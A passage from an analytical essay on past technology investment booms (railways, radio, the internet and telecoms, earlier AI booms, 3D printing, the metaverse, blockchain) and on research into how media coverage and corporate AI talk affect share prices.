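*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) disagrees more sharply. It compares railways that were already paying dividends with companies in other industries. Based on current dividends alone, the railway shares look overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. After Campbell adjusts for each company's dividend growth over the next two years, the overpricing disappears. When he adjusts for six years of growth instead, it returns in 41 weeks. Investors correctly predicted that dividends would rise, as they did until 1847, but not that they would then fall by more than half. Campbell therefore calls the investors short-sighted but rational.

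That defence is weaker than it sounds. If a share pays a constant dividend forever and investors require 5% a year, the first two years of dividends make up only 9% of its value. Investors who get those two years right and the rest wrong will set prices that are consistent but incorrect. Campbell fairly replies that nobody could have foreseen the potato blight of 1845 or the financial crisis of 1847, but Odlyzko's arithmetic doesn't depend on either event.

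The best excuse for the investors of the 1840s is that they had seen an earlier railway boom pay off. That boom, in the 1830s, cost about £75 million in an economy that produced about £500 million a year. In 1841 it looked like a failure, and railway newspapers were printing letters about whether railways could ever be profitable. Within a few years dividends had risen, and the shareholders who held on had made money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, uses the 1830s boom as a counterexample to the idea that wild speculation always ends badly. People in the 1840s also learned from it to ignore sceptics and hold on when prices fell, which turned out to be the wrong lesson.

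### Radio and RCA

People expected radio to bring news, music and advertising into every home at once, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) seemed the obvious company to invest in. It was the country's leading radio manufacturer, held important patents and ran broadcasts.

Radio needed much less construction than railways because one transmitter could serve a whole city and households bought their own receivers. The boom was therefore mostly in share prices. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, an RCA share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932.

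Much of that 97% fall had nothing to do with radio. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 89% between 1929 and 1932, and a similar fall would have taken RCA's share price to about $62. But RCA fell further, and someone who had bought in 1926, long before the peak, had still lost about two-thirds of their money by 1932.

Meanwhile people kept buying radios. The US census found radios in about 40% of homes in 1930 and more than 80% in 1940. Listeners gained, as did advertisers and the broadcasters who sold them airtime. RCA survived too, but even counting dividends, its shares didn't get back to their 1929 level until the 1960s. By then the company made most of its money from television. Investors who bought at the 1929 price had to wait more than thirty years and rely on a second technology to break even, although they had correctly picked both radio and its leading company.

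### The internet and the telecoms boom

The internet boom consisted of two investment booms, one in shares of companies that sold things online and the other in the cables and equipment that were supposed to carry the traffic.

Online companies promised that whoever grew fastest would own the market, so losses didn't matter yet. The toy shop eToys took in $30 million in 1999. In February 2000 it was worth $7.7 billion, more than 250 times its revenue and 35% more than Toys "R" Us, a profitable chain that took in as much in a day as eToys did in a year. The head of eToys said revenue was growing by 40% a month. At that rate, sales would grow 57-fold in a year, which a very small company can do, but not for long. eToys closed in March 2001.

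Goldfarb and Kirsch trace the Nasdaq index from 1,005 on the day in August 1995 when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public to a peak of 5,132 in March 2000. By September 2002 it had fallen to 1,185, wiping out $4.4 trillion, and after inflation it did not recover until January 2018. Most of the losses fell on people who bought late. Someone who bought the index on the day of Netscape's offering and never sold was still 18% ahead at the bottom, before inflation.

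During the boom, companies spent about $100 billion on new long-distance fibre-optic networks in the United States, and European phone companies spent about €100 billion on licences for mobile internet. The American spending was about 1% of one year's GDP, a far smaller share than in the Railway Mania. Companies in other industries were also buying computers and network equipment. Their technology spending grew rapidly through 2000, but its growth plunged in 2001, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms).

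### The traffic that didn't arrive

Much of the case for new fibre rested on an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest network operators, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in a report in April 1998. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced how it got into the report. In a later message in the same discussion, Odlyzko added that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not about all internet traffic.

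American internet traffic did double about every 100 days in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* estimates that from 1997 it roughly doubled each year. That is still an extraordinary rate, but over four years it multiplies traffic by 16, compared with about 25,000 if traffic doubles every 100 days.

Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculates that if it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, 500 million internet users would each have accounted for about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. But in late 2000 the head of Level 3, which was building a large fibre network, was still citing the rapid doubling as proof that supply couldn't catch up with demand.

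Some builders hoped that cheap capacity would create its own traffic. Odlyzko found little sign of this on a link between Switzerland and the United States that served Swiss universities. The operators tripled the badly congested link's capacity at the end of 1998, but traffic grew only slightly faster, and only for a short time. Between May 1996 and February 2001, capacity grew about a hundredfold and traffic about twentyfold. This is only one link, but it fits the wider pattern of supply growing faster than demand.

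In the United States, carriers left most of the new fibre "dark", with no equipment sending light through it. Laying some spare fibre is good planning, because digging a trench costs far more than adding strands to a cable. But several carriers dug along the same routes, each expecting to win a large share of traffic that didn't exist. Better equipment also let each strand carry far more data, so the traffic that did arrive needed fewer strands than carriers had planned for.

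The false statistic was only one cause. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the episode makes sense only when changes in both technology and regulation are considered. A 1996 US law had opened telephone markets to new competitors, who needed their own networks. Forecasts became very uncertain, and a simple number from a respected company must have been attractive.

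### How a loan became revenue and then a loss

Many of the new carriers had little cash and few customers, so equipment makers lent them the money to buy equipment. In 1998 Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young carrier that connected office buildings by radio. Lucent's Canadian rival, Nortel, also lent to its customers.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a manufacturer spends $70 million making equipment and sells it to a start-up carrier for $100 million, lending the carrier the full price. The manufacturer immediately reports $100 million of revenue and $30 million of profit, even though it has received no cash, only the carrier's promise to repay the loan.

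For a year the carrier pays 10% interest on the loan with money raised from its own investors, and the manufacturer reports the interest as income too. Then the investors stop providing money and the carrier goes bankrupt. The manufacturer gets back $20 million of the $100 million it lent and has to report a loss of $80 million.

| Event | Effect on reported profit | Effect on cash |
|---|---:|---:|
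| Sells the equipment on credit | +$30 million | −$70 million |
| Collects a year's interest | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Customer goes bankrupt | −$80 million | +$20 million |
| **Total** | **−$40 million** | **−$40 million** |

The sale lost money overall, but the accounts showed a profit for more than a year. If investors valued the manufacturer at 25 times its yearly profit, the original $30 million could have added $750 million to its market value. Rising sales would also have looked like independent evidence of demand for network equipment, even though the manufacturer had paid for that demand itself.

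Lending to customers can be a legitimate way to sell. Car makers do it routinely, and most of their customers repay because their wages don't depend on the car industry. The carriers could repay only if the telecoms boom continued. When it ended, manufacturers lost both their loans and their new orders, and barely used equipment from bankrupt carriers competed with their new products. Winstar, one of the carriers, went bankrupt in April 2001. Some AI suppliers now fund their customers too, so it matters whether those customers could pay without a continuing boom.

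Carriers created revenue without lending anyone money by swapping capacity on their cables. Suppose two carriers each sell the other twenty years' use of a cable for $100 million. The payments cancel out. If each reports its sale as revenue immediately but spreads the cost of its purchase over twenty years, each has $100 million of new revenue and only $5 million of new costs in the first year.

Some of these capacity swaps made sense, since a carrier with cables across America might need capacity across the Atlantic. But two carriers with unused cables could also swap capacity that neither needed and appear to be growing. Global Crossing and Qwest both made such deals. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and Qwest later had to withdraw revenue it had reported from swaps.

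### Right about the technology, wrong about the profits

In each of these booms, people who thought the technology would be important were right, and some famous sceptics were wrong. Odlyzko recalls that Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. The enthusiasts still lost money because several other things also had to be true to justify the high share prices.

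One of these is timing. The railways eventually took in far more than the £60 million that investors had counted on, with revenue reaching £109 million a year, or 6% of GDP, by 1905. But at a required return of 5%, a pound of profit that arrives in thirty years instead of five is worth 70% less today. Investors in fibre also correctly predicted growth but misjudged its speed.

Competition did as much damage. Established railways built extra lines partly to keep rivals out of their territory. According to Campbell, the ten largest railways more than doubled their mileage between 1847 and 1850, while their receipts rose by only 44%. Receipts per mile therefore fell by about 31%, even though customers were using railways more than ever. Carriers that laid fibre along the same routes had a worse version of this problem. An extra strand already in the ground costs almost nothing to use, so each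 carrier would rather sell capacity at a very low price than leave it unused.

Investors also couldn't tell who would end up with the profits. Google would profit most from online advertising, but its shares weren't on the stock market in 2000, so even investors who were right about online advertising couldn't buy them there. Yahoo, which had one of the best-known websites, considered search so unimportant that it paid other companies, including Google, to provide it.

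Someone who is confident that AI will matter therefore needs separate reasons to think that the revenue will arrive in time, that competition won't erode it, and that it will go to today's AI companies.

### Did overbuilding help later users?

Investors' losses in past booms paid for useful infrastructure, as people who defend booms often say. Britain kept its railways, and internet companies of the 2000s inherited cheap fibre. But if companies would have built the same things a little later anyway, the boom only brought them forward and may have wasted money.

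Railway mileage gives a rough idea of how much time the mania saved. Britain added about 700 miles a year from 1845 to 1852, and about 390 a year from 1852 to 1860, when there was no mania on that scale. At the slower rate, it would have taken until about 1858 to reach the 1852 mileage, so the mania perhaps brought the network forward by six years. That could be an overestimate, because the mania had used up many of the best routes and may have put investors off, which would have slowed building after 1852. But many people in 1843 thought the network was almost finished, so without the mania Britain might have built even more slowly, and the time saved could be more than six years.

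Building early is worthwhile for the country if each year's benefits exceed the yearly cost of the money tied up. On the rough figures above, a mile of new line cost £30,000, or £1,200 a year at 4% interest, and earned its owners £650 a year. To make up the difference, customers would have had to gain at least £550 a year beyond the £1,300 they paid in fares and freight charges, or about 42% more. That seems plausible for an average line, since coal carried by road could double in price within a dozen miles of the mine. A second line along the same route would be much less likely to pass this test.

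The historian Mark Casson designed a 13,000-mile rail network that would have served Britain as well in 1914 as its actual 20,000 miles did, and cost about 25% less to build. *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) traces much of the waste to the 1830s and 1840s. But Odlyzko doubts that the government would have done better, because leading politicians wanted straight lines between big cities, which turned out to be expensive mistakes. Casson also had the benefit of hindsight. A fairer comparison would be with what people in the 1840s would have built if investors had been more cautious, but nobody knows what that was.

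The mania also had wider effects that economists can't easily add up. In 1847 *The Times* blamed railway spending for depriving other businesses of money during the financial crisis. Odlyzko notes that railway construction employed about twice as many people as the British Army that year, and he takes seriously the argument that this spending kept Britain out of a depression. Both could be right, since the same spending can help unemployed labourers and hurt merchants who need loans.

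The case for the telecoms boom is weaker. A railway carried passengers as soon as it opened, but dark fibre, which is cable nobody is using yet, benefits people only by pushing down prices. Prices did fall. Caslon's *Boom profile* reports an OECD estimate that American companies sold international networks worth over $30 billion to foreign buyers for $4 billion between 2000 and 2004. If both sets of owners needed to earn 10% a year on what they had spent, the original owners would have needed $3 billion a year and the new owners only $400 million, so the new owners could charge much less.

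Most of that saving was a transfer from the old shareholders to the new owners and their customers, not an overall gain. Low prices would have produced an overall gain if they led people to do things online that they wouldn't have done otherwise. Some people surely did, but traffic on the Swiss link grew hardly any faster when capacity increased, and most households were still held back by slow home connections, which long-distance cables didn't improve. Carriers that waited four years would also have saved four years of financing costs. At 10% a year, those costs add 46% to the price of a cable that nobody needs until then.

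Fibre laid during the internet boom was still usable when traffic grew to fill it. Carriers could put newer equipment on the ends of old cables, much as railways could run better trains on old routes. Data centre buildings and their power connections might keep their value in a similar way, but the chips inside them won't. If AI companies build far too much too early, less of their investment will therefore remain useful to later users than it did with railways or fibre.

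## Booms whose technology fell short of its promise

Investors have also poured money into technologies that disappointed. One of them was AI, which had two booms before the present one.

### Promises and winters

Government money paid for the first AI boom. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that such promises helped win the field generous funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Researchers delivered much less than they had promised. But the AI scientist Hans Moravec recalled that they felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last, so they promised more.

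In the early 1970s the agency cut some contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. Britain also cut its funding after the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a 1973 report. Periods like this, when funding and interest dry up, are called **AI winters**. A computer finally beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997.

Private investors joined the second boom, in the 1980s. Its main product was the **expert system**, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. The best-known success was XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each order at the computer maker DEC. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year. Keeping it working also required expensive rewriting.

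Few other companies had a system like XCON. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, reports that 1986 forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Actual revenue was about $400 million, so the forecasts were 5 to 30 times too high. These numbers are rough, because even reputable magazines disagreed about the size of the market.

Customers had to supply most of the expertise, and many of the programs used Lisp, a language few corporate programmers knew. Palladian, a start-up that raised more than $20 million, charged $136,000 for a copy of its factory-planning program in 1987. Later that year it sold the whole product to a competitor for $30,000.

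The expert systems that companies did put to use often worked. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) traced commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue and found that about a third were still thriving in 1992. Companies had mostly stopped using the rest, more often because users had never accepted them or the developers who understood them had left than because the systems had failed technically or economically. The true survival rate may be lower, since abandoned systems are harder to trace.

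### The market for Lisp machines

Lisp ran slowly on ordinary computers, so several companies built machines designed for it. The largest was Symbolics, a spin-off from MIT. Its product sales fell from $101.6 million in its 1986 financial year to $55.6 million in 1988, according to *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues. The company had stopped attracting new customers, but its revenue from services such as training and consulting doubled over the same period, to $25.5 million, which suggests that many existing customers were still using their machines.

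One reason was that ordinary computers caught up. Suppose a specialised machine runs Lisp four times as fast as an ordinary one at the same price. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months and the specialised design doesn't improve, its lead disappears in three years. Symbolics did improve its machines and cut the price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but much larger companies were improving the alternatives.

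Demand had also been weaker than it looked. Many buyers depended on military research money, and Graylin and colleagues link part of the fall in sales to the end of funding for the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme. Phillips adds that the hype led many people to buy machines they didn't know what to do with. Symbolics' rival Lisp Machines Inc., which had raised $40 million, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, and Symbolics did the same in 1993.

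### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year project to build computers that reasoned by logic. The planners also hoped for machines that could understand continuous speech and translate between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

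Japan's programme prompted much more spending elsewhere. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two expert-system companies, warned in a 1983 book that Japan could use AI to become the world's dominant industrial power. The United States started a programme worth $1 billion, Europe one worth $1.5 billion and Britain one worth $500 million. Together they planned to spend about seven times as much as Japan did. This spending was better evidence of fear of Japan than of AI's prospects. Garvey quotes someone at a conference on the American programme who already considered it a success because "We've got the money."

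Japan's project missed many of its targets. The organisers had first talked of a machine with 1,000 processors working in parallel, but the one they showed in 1989 had 64 (Los Angeles Times, 1989). In 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone. According to a New York Times report from that June, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the computer industry had moved in a different direction while the project kept to its plan.

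The FGCS project did train hundreds of engineers, and Garvey points out that it had never planned any commercial products. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel put its economic impact at close to zero but thought its long-run impact would probably be enormous.

### Wrong about AI, or forty years early?

The enthusiasts of the 1980s were right that computers would one day do skilled mental work. Phones now recognise speech and translate between Japanese and English, as the Fifth Generation's planners had hoped. But the systems that do this learn from enormous amounts of data, whereas the 1980s companies wrote rules by hand.

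The planners' goals held up better than their method. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, noted that replacing "logic" with "neural networks" throughout the plan would make it almost identical to the plan for Japan's next computing project. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are the basis of today's AI. But switching to them in 1982 probably wouldn't have saved the boom, because computers were far too slow. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a dollar in 1982 bought about a millionth of what it bought in 2022.

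For an investor, being forty years early is almost as bad as being wrong. At a required return of 10% a year, $1 billion of profit that arrives in forty years is worth $22 million today. In this case the profits also went to different companies.

Whether the expert systems boom counts as a failure depends on how broadly we define the technology. It failed if we mean expert systems, but was only early if we mean AI as a whole. If the definition is broad enough, no boom can be called a failure, because something in the category may still succeed. Anyone counting failed booms should therefore define each technology narrowly enough that investors at the time could have bought it. People who concluded from the AI winters that AI would never matter made the opposite mistake and judged the whole field by one method.

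### Three later disappointments

Around 2013, enthusiasts expected most homes to have a **3D printer**, a machine that builds objects layer by layer, usually from plastic. In 2013, the manufacturer Stratasys bought MakerBot, the best-known maker of home printers, for $403 million in shares. Shares in its competitor 3D Systems reached about $97 in January 2014 and were below $10 two years later. In 2014, the research firm Gartner forecast that yearly shipments of all 3D printers would pass 2.3 million by 2018. Sales of desktop printers in 2018 were about 600,000.

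Home 3D printing later recovered. A MakerBot cost about $2,200 in 2012, and by 2025 a better machine from the Chinese company Bambu Lab cost less than $300. Manufacturers shipped more than a million low-cost printers in the first quarter of 2025. Home 3D printing is still mainly a hobby, though, and the investors of 2013 mostly owned companies that didn't benefit from the recovery.

The **metaverse** was supposed to be a shared virtual world where people would work, shop and meet. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to pursue it, and Gartner predicted in 2022 that a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day there by 2026. Nothing close to that has happened. Meta's own virtual world, Horizon Worlds, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained.

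Reality Labs, the Meta division responsible, had lost nearly $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, reports that it lost another $4.13 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $443 million, a loss of more than $9 for every dollar of sales. Its revenue was less than 1% of the $64.6 billion that Meta (2026) reported for the quarter.

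Reality Labs spent some of this money on smart glasses rather than the metaverse, and the glasses have sold better and may yet pay off. But the losses weaken the argument that a company wouldn't risk so much money on something trivial. Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AI, under the same chief executive. A company that can lose $88 billion without going bankrupt is also taking less of a risk than the size of the sum suggests.

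A **blockchain** is a record that many parties keep jointly, so that none of them has to trust a single record-keeper. In 2017 Gartner forecast that blockchain would add $176 billion of business value by 2025 and $3.1 trillion by 2030. The shipping company Maersk and IBM launched a blockchain for tracking cargo in 2018 and announced its closure in 2022, because too little of the industry had cooperated to make it profitable. Also in 2022, the Australian stock exchange wrote off about A$250 million it had spent on a blockchain system for settling trades.

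By late 2025 there were more than $300 billion of stablecoins, digital tokens that keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. Stablecoins run on blockchains. Some businesses use them for payments, but most of the demand comes from cryptocurrency trading. For most other business records, an ordinary database run by a company that everyone trusts does the same job as a blockchain and is simpler.

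### Does the hype cycle predict a recovery?

People who back a disappointing technology often say disappointment is a normal stage. They point to Gartner's hype cycle, a curve on which expectations rise to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climb slowly to a plateau where the technology is in productive use. The blockchain critic David Gerard complains that promoters use the curve to excuse failure, since it makes any slump look like a step towards success.

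Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle, in which inflated expectations collapse into a trough before the technology recovers and is widely adopted. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed about two decades of Gartner's yearly charts. Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year's chart, and only a handful moved along the curve roughly as Gartner describes. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

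Gartner's hype cycle charts resemble the list that researchers need to measure how often booms form around unimportant technologies, because Gartner drew them up before anyone knew the outcomes. Their main weakness is that Gartner picks technologies people are already excited about, which leaves few unhyped technologies to compare them with. Gartner's analysts also place each technology on the curve by judgement. A technology that disappears from the charts hasn't necessarily failed, because Gartner also drops or renames technologies for other reasons.

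### Signs that were visible at the time

Before the outcome was known, observers might have distinguished these cases from railways, radio and the internet by checking whether paying customers kept using the technology and whether the same performance was getting cheaper.

| Technology and date | Repeat use by paying customers | Cost of the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1845 | Heavy on existing lines | New lines cost more than planned |
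| Radio, late 1920s | Millions of households listened | Falling |
| Internet, 1999 | Millions paid for access every month | Falling fast |
| Expert systems, 1986 | A few successes, many prototypes | Falling, but faster for ordinary computers |
| Home 3D printing, 2014 | Mostly hobbyists | Falling |
| Metaverse, 2022 | Very little | Headsets sold at a heavy loss |
| Business blockchain, 2018 | Mostly trials | No clear advantage over databases |

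Repeat use distinguishes technologies that lasted from those that fell short better than falling cost does. Railways lasted without getting cheaper to build, and 3D printers got cheaper for years before many people wanted one. Sales alone can mislead because they include Lisp machines and 3D printers that buyers don't use.

Outsiders could often have checked whether customers kept using a technology, though this was sometimes difficult. Railway companies published their receipts, but the figures for Horizon Worlds came from a leak, and Gill needed a telephone survey to find out which expert systems companies still used. Suppliers' finances were not a reliable guide to continued use. Around 1990, the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies reported that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years, while many of the companies selling them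 were in trouble.

Warnings from sceptics were easier to find. In a 1983 review of Feigenbaum's book, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noted that American researchers had claimed 25 years earlier to be close to achieving Japan's goals. A venture capitalist called AI "faddish" at an MIT conference the same year. But the internet and the railways had sceptics too, so having sceptics doesn't distinguish a bad boom from a good one. Weizenbaum's objection was more useful than most because anyone could compare the old promises with the results.

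These signs come from a few cases with known outcomes, so they probably look more reliable than they are. They are also more useful for predicting the next few years than the next forty. In 1986 neural networks had almost no paying customers, and an investor relying on these signs would have dismissed the method that later made AI important.

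## What media coverage does to prices

It can be hard to find out whether customers keep using a technology, but news coverage of AI is easy to see. Its value as evidence depends on how it relates to share prices. Journalists may report facts about a company's value that investors didn't know, or describe price changes that have already happened. An article may also move a price without containing any new facts.

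Favourable coverage accompanies rising prices in all three cases, but the timing of the price changes differs. Suppose a newspaper praises a company on Tuesday. If the article contains real news, the shares should rise and stay up. If it only describes Monday's rise, the shares should not move further. If it merely makes readers enthusiastic, the shares should rise and then fall back as calmer traders sell to them.

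### One column and its authors

In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Tetlock (2007) applied this test to "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal column that explains the previous day's share price movements. For each column from 1984 to 1999, a program counted the words in 77 categories, such as words of failure or weakness. Tetlock combined the counts into a single measure of pessimism.

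After a column one standard deviation more pessimistic than average, the Dow Jones index did 0.081% worse the next day, then made up 0.068% over the following four days. The remaining 0.013% is small enough to be chance. The recovery suggests that the column contained little real news, and the initial fall suggests that it did more than describe the past. But the column also became slightly gloomier after the market fell.

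These effects are far too small to explain a boom. Suppose a cheerful column raises prices as much as a gloomy one lowers them, and one appears every trading day for a year. Prices would rise by about 22% if none of the effect wore off, and by about 3% with the reversal Tetlock found. The effect on small companies' shares lasted longer, and most of the effect on the Dow came from the 1990s.

A gloomy column might also just reflect a gloomy mood among investors, who would have sold anyway. Dougal, Engelberg and colleagues (2011), in *Journalists and the Stock Market*, got around this problem by looking at who wrote the column. Between 1970 and 2007, 25 journalists wrote it regularly, often on a fixed rota that didn't depend on investors' mood. In late 1972, for example, one journalist wrote nearly every Friday and another wrote most of the other days.

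The columnist's name alone helped predict the Dow's return. Adding it to the usual predictors explained about 35% more of the daily variation in returns. The absolute gain was small because daily returns are almost unpredictable. If the usual predictors explained 2% of the variation, adding the name would raise that to 2.7%. A typical bullish or bearish columnist moved the market by a few hundredths of a percent. The effect was larger after big price moves, which some columnists tended to amplify and others to dampen.

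Editors might have assigned certain writers after a crash, so Dougal and colleagues also predicted each day's author from past schedules alone. The effect was somewhat weaker with the predicted authors but still there. This is good evidence that a journalist's slant can move prices slightly.

### When the newspaper doesn't arrive

Coverage has a much larger effect on how much people trade than on prices. *The Causal Impact of Media in Financial Markets* (Engelberg and Parsons, 2009 draft; published 2011) studied small investors around 19 American cities from 1991 to 1996. When a large company announced its earnings, investors everywhere could learn the same facts, but only some local newspapers reported them. Where the local paper did, investors traded nearly 50% more of the company's shares.

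Engelberg and Parsons tested whether newspaper coverage leads local people to trade or newspapers just cover the companies that local people already want to trade. They looked at days with blizzards or hailstorms, when newspapers printed much the same stories but had trouble delivering them. On those days the link between coverage and trading disappeared, though bad weather alone didn't reduce trading.

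Newspaper strikes have a similar effect. In *The Media and the Diffusion of Information in Financial Markets*, Peress found that trading volume fell 12% on days when national newspapers were on strike, while the market's average return didn't change. He also found that newspapers spread the previous day's news, which helps prices reflect it. So some coverage fits the first possibility, even when the facts are a day old.

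More trading doesn't necessarily raise prices, because every purchase is also a sale. But sometimes an article raises a company's share price sharply. In 2001 the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev described how shares in EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, jumped after a front-page New York Times article in May 1998 about its cancer research. The shares closed at about $12 on the Friday before the article and near $52 on the Monday after it. Yet the journal *Nature* and several newspapers, including the New York Times, had reported the research more than five months earlier.

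EntreMed's shares also stayed above $30 for the next three weeks, so someone using only the timing test would have concluded that the article contained real news. A price can stay up for weeks after a rise that had little to do with new facts. But Huberman and Regev chose this case because it was extreme, so it shows what coverage can do to a small company, not what it usually does.

More recent evidence on large companies is weaker. Verma, Dhanuka and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics*, scored the tone of 90,579 headlines about 26 large American companies from 2015 to 2025. Across the whole group, neither tone nor returns predicted the other. They found links for some individual companies, but some could be luck. With 26 companies and a standard 5% test, we would expect one or two false links in each direction.

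### Coverage in earlier booms

If Shiller is right that price rises and stories feed each other, coverage should matter most during a boom. During the internet boom, a company could raise its share price just by changing its name. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), the economists Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied companies that added ".com" or similar to their names. Their shares gained about 74% more than expected in the ten days around the announcement. The gain was similar for companies that had little to do with the internet, and it showed no sign of reversing soon afterwards.

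After the crash, companies started removing ".com" from their names. A later study by Rau and colleagues found that their shares gained about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Neither adding nor removing ".com" changed what the companies sold, though a new name can signal new plans. In *What's in a name.com?*, Lee (2001) found larger gains when a company made other strategic changes along with the new name. So investors may have responded to changes in the business as well as to the name.

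News coverage of internet companies seems to have had much less effect on their share prices. For *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble* (2009), Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues read 171,488 news items about 458 internet companies that had recently gone public and 458 similar companies in other industries, and classified each item as good, bad or neutral. Coverage was more positive for the internet companies than for the others while share prices were rising, and more negative while they were falling.

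From January 1997 to the peak in March 2000, internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the others. Differences in media coverage explained only 2.9% of that gap, or about 48 points. That figure might understate the media's influence, because an article about how the internet would change everything could raise the price of every internet share without being news about any one company.

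The railway press of the 1840s had a financial incentive to encourage a boom. The *Railway Times* earned an estimated £14,000 a week from railway companies' advertisements. *The Times* of London published editorials attacking the speculation. After prices collapsed in October 1845, the *Railway Times* spent two months accusing *The Times* of causing the crash.

Campbell, Turner and Walker (2012), in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, compared this coverage with the weekly prices of 591 railway shares. They found that the press responded to price changes, but its forecasts didn't affect prices. Companies that got more coverage didn't have higher returns after controlling for other factors. Critical editorials in *The Times* and *The Economist* didn't cause the crash either. Reports of recent events may have affected prices, which would fit the idea that newspapers mainly helped by spreading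 facts.

This result can be reconciled with Tetlock's. The effect Tetlock found mostly disappeared within a week, so a study of weekly prices would have had little chance of detecting it.

| Study | Coverage examined | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock | Tone of a daily market column | Gloom lowered prices by 0.08%, mostly reversed within a week |
| Dougal and colleagues | Who wrote the same column | Prices moved by a few hundredths of a percent |
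| Engelberg and Parsons | Local reports of company earnings | Local trading rose by nearly 50% |
| Peress | Newspaper strikes | Trading fell by 12%, but average returns didn't change |
| Verma and colleagues | Headlines about 26 large companies | No general link between tone and returns |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | News about internet companies | Explained 2.9% of the gap in returns |
| Campbell and colleagues | Railway press in the 1840s | Followed prices, with no sign that it fed or ended the boom |

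Media coverage probably explains little of a price rise that lasts for years, at least in the shares of large companies. But these methods would miss a slower effect, in which years of stories persuade almost everyone that a technology is the future, because there would be no group of investors who hadn't heard the stories to use as a comparison.

### What the news about AI is like

AI coverage includes warnings as well as praise, although people who call it hype often assume that it is favourable. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news emphasises caution about AI more than news elsewhere does. Much of the difference reflects the generally more negative tone of North American coverage. A count of AI headlines therefore mixes articles about new medicines with articles about lost jobs. Both may treat AI as important, but they don't give readers the same reasons to buy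 AI shares.

Articles about AI's dangers aren't consistently related to share prices. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 into four kinds of AI risk. Only news about misinformation was reliably linked to returns. Shares that tended to do well when this news was unexpectedly heavy earned about half a percent a month more than shares that tended to do badly at those times.

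When four kinds of risk are tested, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one will pass a standard 5% test by luck. Shen's result held up in several further checks, but it also appears in the years before ChatGPT, so the current boom can't have produced it. The result concerns how exposed companies are to the news, so it doesn't show whether the articles themselves moved prices.

### Companies that talk about AI

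Companies create much of the AI news themselves. According to the data company FactSet, more than 300 companies in the S&P 500 mentioned AI on their earnings calls in late 2025. Some were investing heavily in it, and others may have mentioned it only because investors wanted to hear about it. Exaggerating a company's use of AI is called **AI washing**.

Li (2025) compared what American companies said about AI with what they did. According to the summary in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026), a company's talk about AI barely predicted how many AI specialists it would later employ. Talk raised share prices around earnings announcements, but over the next 180 trading days only real investment in AI was associated with better returns. Funds that specialise in AI mostly held companies that were making such investments, so some professionals could distinguish talk from investment.

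Wen and Guo found a similar pattern among Chinese companies from 2018 to 2025. The shares of companies with the most exaggerated AI claims did unusually well for three to six months after the claims, then unusually badly over the next six months. Long-term investors such as social security funds reduced their holdings, and visits to the companies seem to have helped them spot the exaggeration.

Their finding that these claims didn't predict real investment is less surprising because they measured the claims by multiplying how often a company used AI terms by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave its presentation slides. A company that talked a lot about AI and described it accurately would therefore score low. Li's result is better evidence that talk in general is uninformative.

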